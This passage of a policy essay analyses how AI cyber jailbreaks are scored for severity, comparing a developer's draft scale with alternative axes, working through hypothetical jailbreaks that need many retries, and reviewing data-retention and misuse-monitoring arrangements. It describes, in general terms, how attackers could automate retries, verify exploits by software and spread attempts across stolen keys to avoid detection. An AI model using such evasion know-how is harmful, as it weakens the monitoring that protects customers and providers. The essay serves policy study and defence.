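3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

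The four scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if it became more dangerous in combination with another jailbreak.

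If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have scored high, but today it would get CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

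The behaviour demonstrated in the Amazon report would probably get CJS-0 too, since, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same. This seems right for a single known result, but assessors can score only what testers have got the model to do so far, so a broad and easy jailbreak could look harmless until someone tries it on a harder task.

Because the baseline moves, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less severe on this scale if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers can then do more than before. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5, since withdrawing it would achieve little while the competitor's model is available, but the scale is a poor measure of the total danger.

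CNAS proposes four slightly different axes. "Universality" and "unlocks" correspond roughly to breadth and capability gain. "Depth" measures whether a jailbreak works for one message, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself. Anthropic's scale does not score depth separately, but depth was what improved during AISI's two extra days of work. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, and distinguishes publishing a general technique from publishing a prompt that anyone can paste.

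### Many retries or one

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how much weight the scale gives to retries. Both make a model write working exploits for several kinds of unknown flaw, something no other public model can do. The first needs skilled rewording and succeeds on average once in 200 tries, while the second works on the first try. In each case, a researcher spent months finding the technique and told only the developer.

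| Axis | Succeeds once in 200 tries | Works at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | High | High |
| Breadth | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Zero |

The second jailbreak therefore gets a higher total. This is reasonable for someone typing every attempt by hand, since 200 careful attempts could take days.

Suppose someone publishes a program that does the rewording and retrying for the first jailbreak. Discoverability rises from zero to the full score, and ease of weaponisation becomes harder to score. Anthropic gives low scores to jailbreaks that need "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries", but it defines the axis by human effort, and the user of this program only has to start it. Scoring the human effort seems better, because the number of retries alone is a poor guide to who can carry out the attack.

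Retries cost a little money and take a little time. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a try with 1,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens would cost 5 cents. An average of 200 tries would cost $10 and take 33 minutes at ten seconds each.

In cybersecurity, software can often check the results as well. An attacker can run a supposed exploit against their own copy of the target program and discard it if it fails. Someone asking for help with a chemical weapon has no such quick test. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if an expert has to sort good outputs from bad ones, but many exploits can be sorted without an expert.

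Retries mainly help the defender by making the attack easier to notice. On average, the first jailbreak fails 199 times for every success, so if 100 people each use the program until it works once, they send about 20,000 similar requests. With the second jailbreak, each person may send only one request, with no failures. A provider can use this difference only if it stores and links requests.

### Thirty days of stored traffic

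The 30-day rule changed nothing for ordinary Claude users, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes. According to Anthropic's help article, the rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and replies. The rule also applied when these organisations used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the stored data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

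Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule conflicted with privacy requirements in regulated industries and led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the research company Forrester, notes that once a provider stores conversations for safety monitoring, customers also have to consider whether a government might see them.

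Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. It called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI agreed about the danger but chose a different remedy. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. On 19 August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is designed to find such patterns and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies. The data stays on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the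 customer controls.

Anthropic announced a similar arrangement at the start of September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. When they find something, they alert the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks.

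This arrangement suits cases like Storm-2139, where criminals used keys stolen from real customers. The customer is the victim, wants to know about the misuse, and can replace the key. It would work less well if the attacker ran the customer's security team or had set up the company as a front, because the warning would go to the attacker. Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible organisations, which should make a front harder to use.

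Separate storage may also make it harder to compare activity across customers. An attacker who spreads 200 tries over 20 stolen keys might leave only ten requests in each customer's logs. Whether the system can still link them depends on what information leaves each customer's account. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata and safety signals. More detailed signals make a distributed attack easier to detect but also make the arrangement less private.

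Some checks need very little stored data. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse immediately after it replies. Following a short added instruction, the model states what kind of harm is involved, if any, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

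This check comes too late to stop the reply it assesses. As with batch prediction, though, the attacker gets no immediate verdict to learn from, whereas a fallback notice provides one. The model making the assessment has just processed the attacker's prompt, which might cause it to err a second time.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since reduced the safety margin. In August, it wrote that biology requests blocked on Fable 5 now went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the company expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that its customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly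 because of these interruptions.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that block the same risky exchanges as before but allow some vulnerability discovery. This change came less than three months after the government acted on a report that Fable 5 could be made to find vulnerabilities. It fits Anthropic's argument that finding vulnerabilities mostly helps defenders and that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin.

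The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division as in June. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has expanded the programmes that verify these applicants, so it now relies more on knowing who is asking and less on judging the request alone.

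Thirty-day retention remains the default for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company is introducing the customer-controlled alternative in phases, and that eligible organisations can meanwhile use the model with zero retention for their own internal software. The live classifiers still check their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. Until these customers get the alternative, they have less protection against attacks spread over many requests than the level Anthropic called essential in August.

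The severity scale has developed more slowly, and in late November Anthropic still presented it as an early draft. Researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable through a programme that Anthropic opened after the withdrawal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the programme's openness, since anyone may take part without signing a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme doesn't cover jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons.
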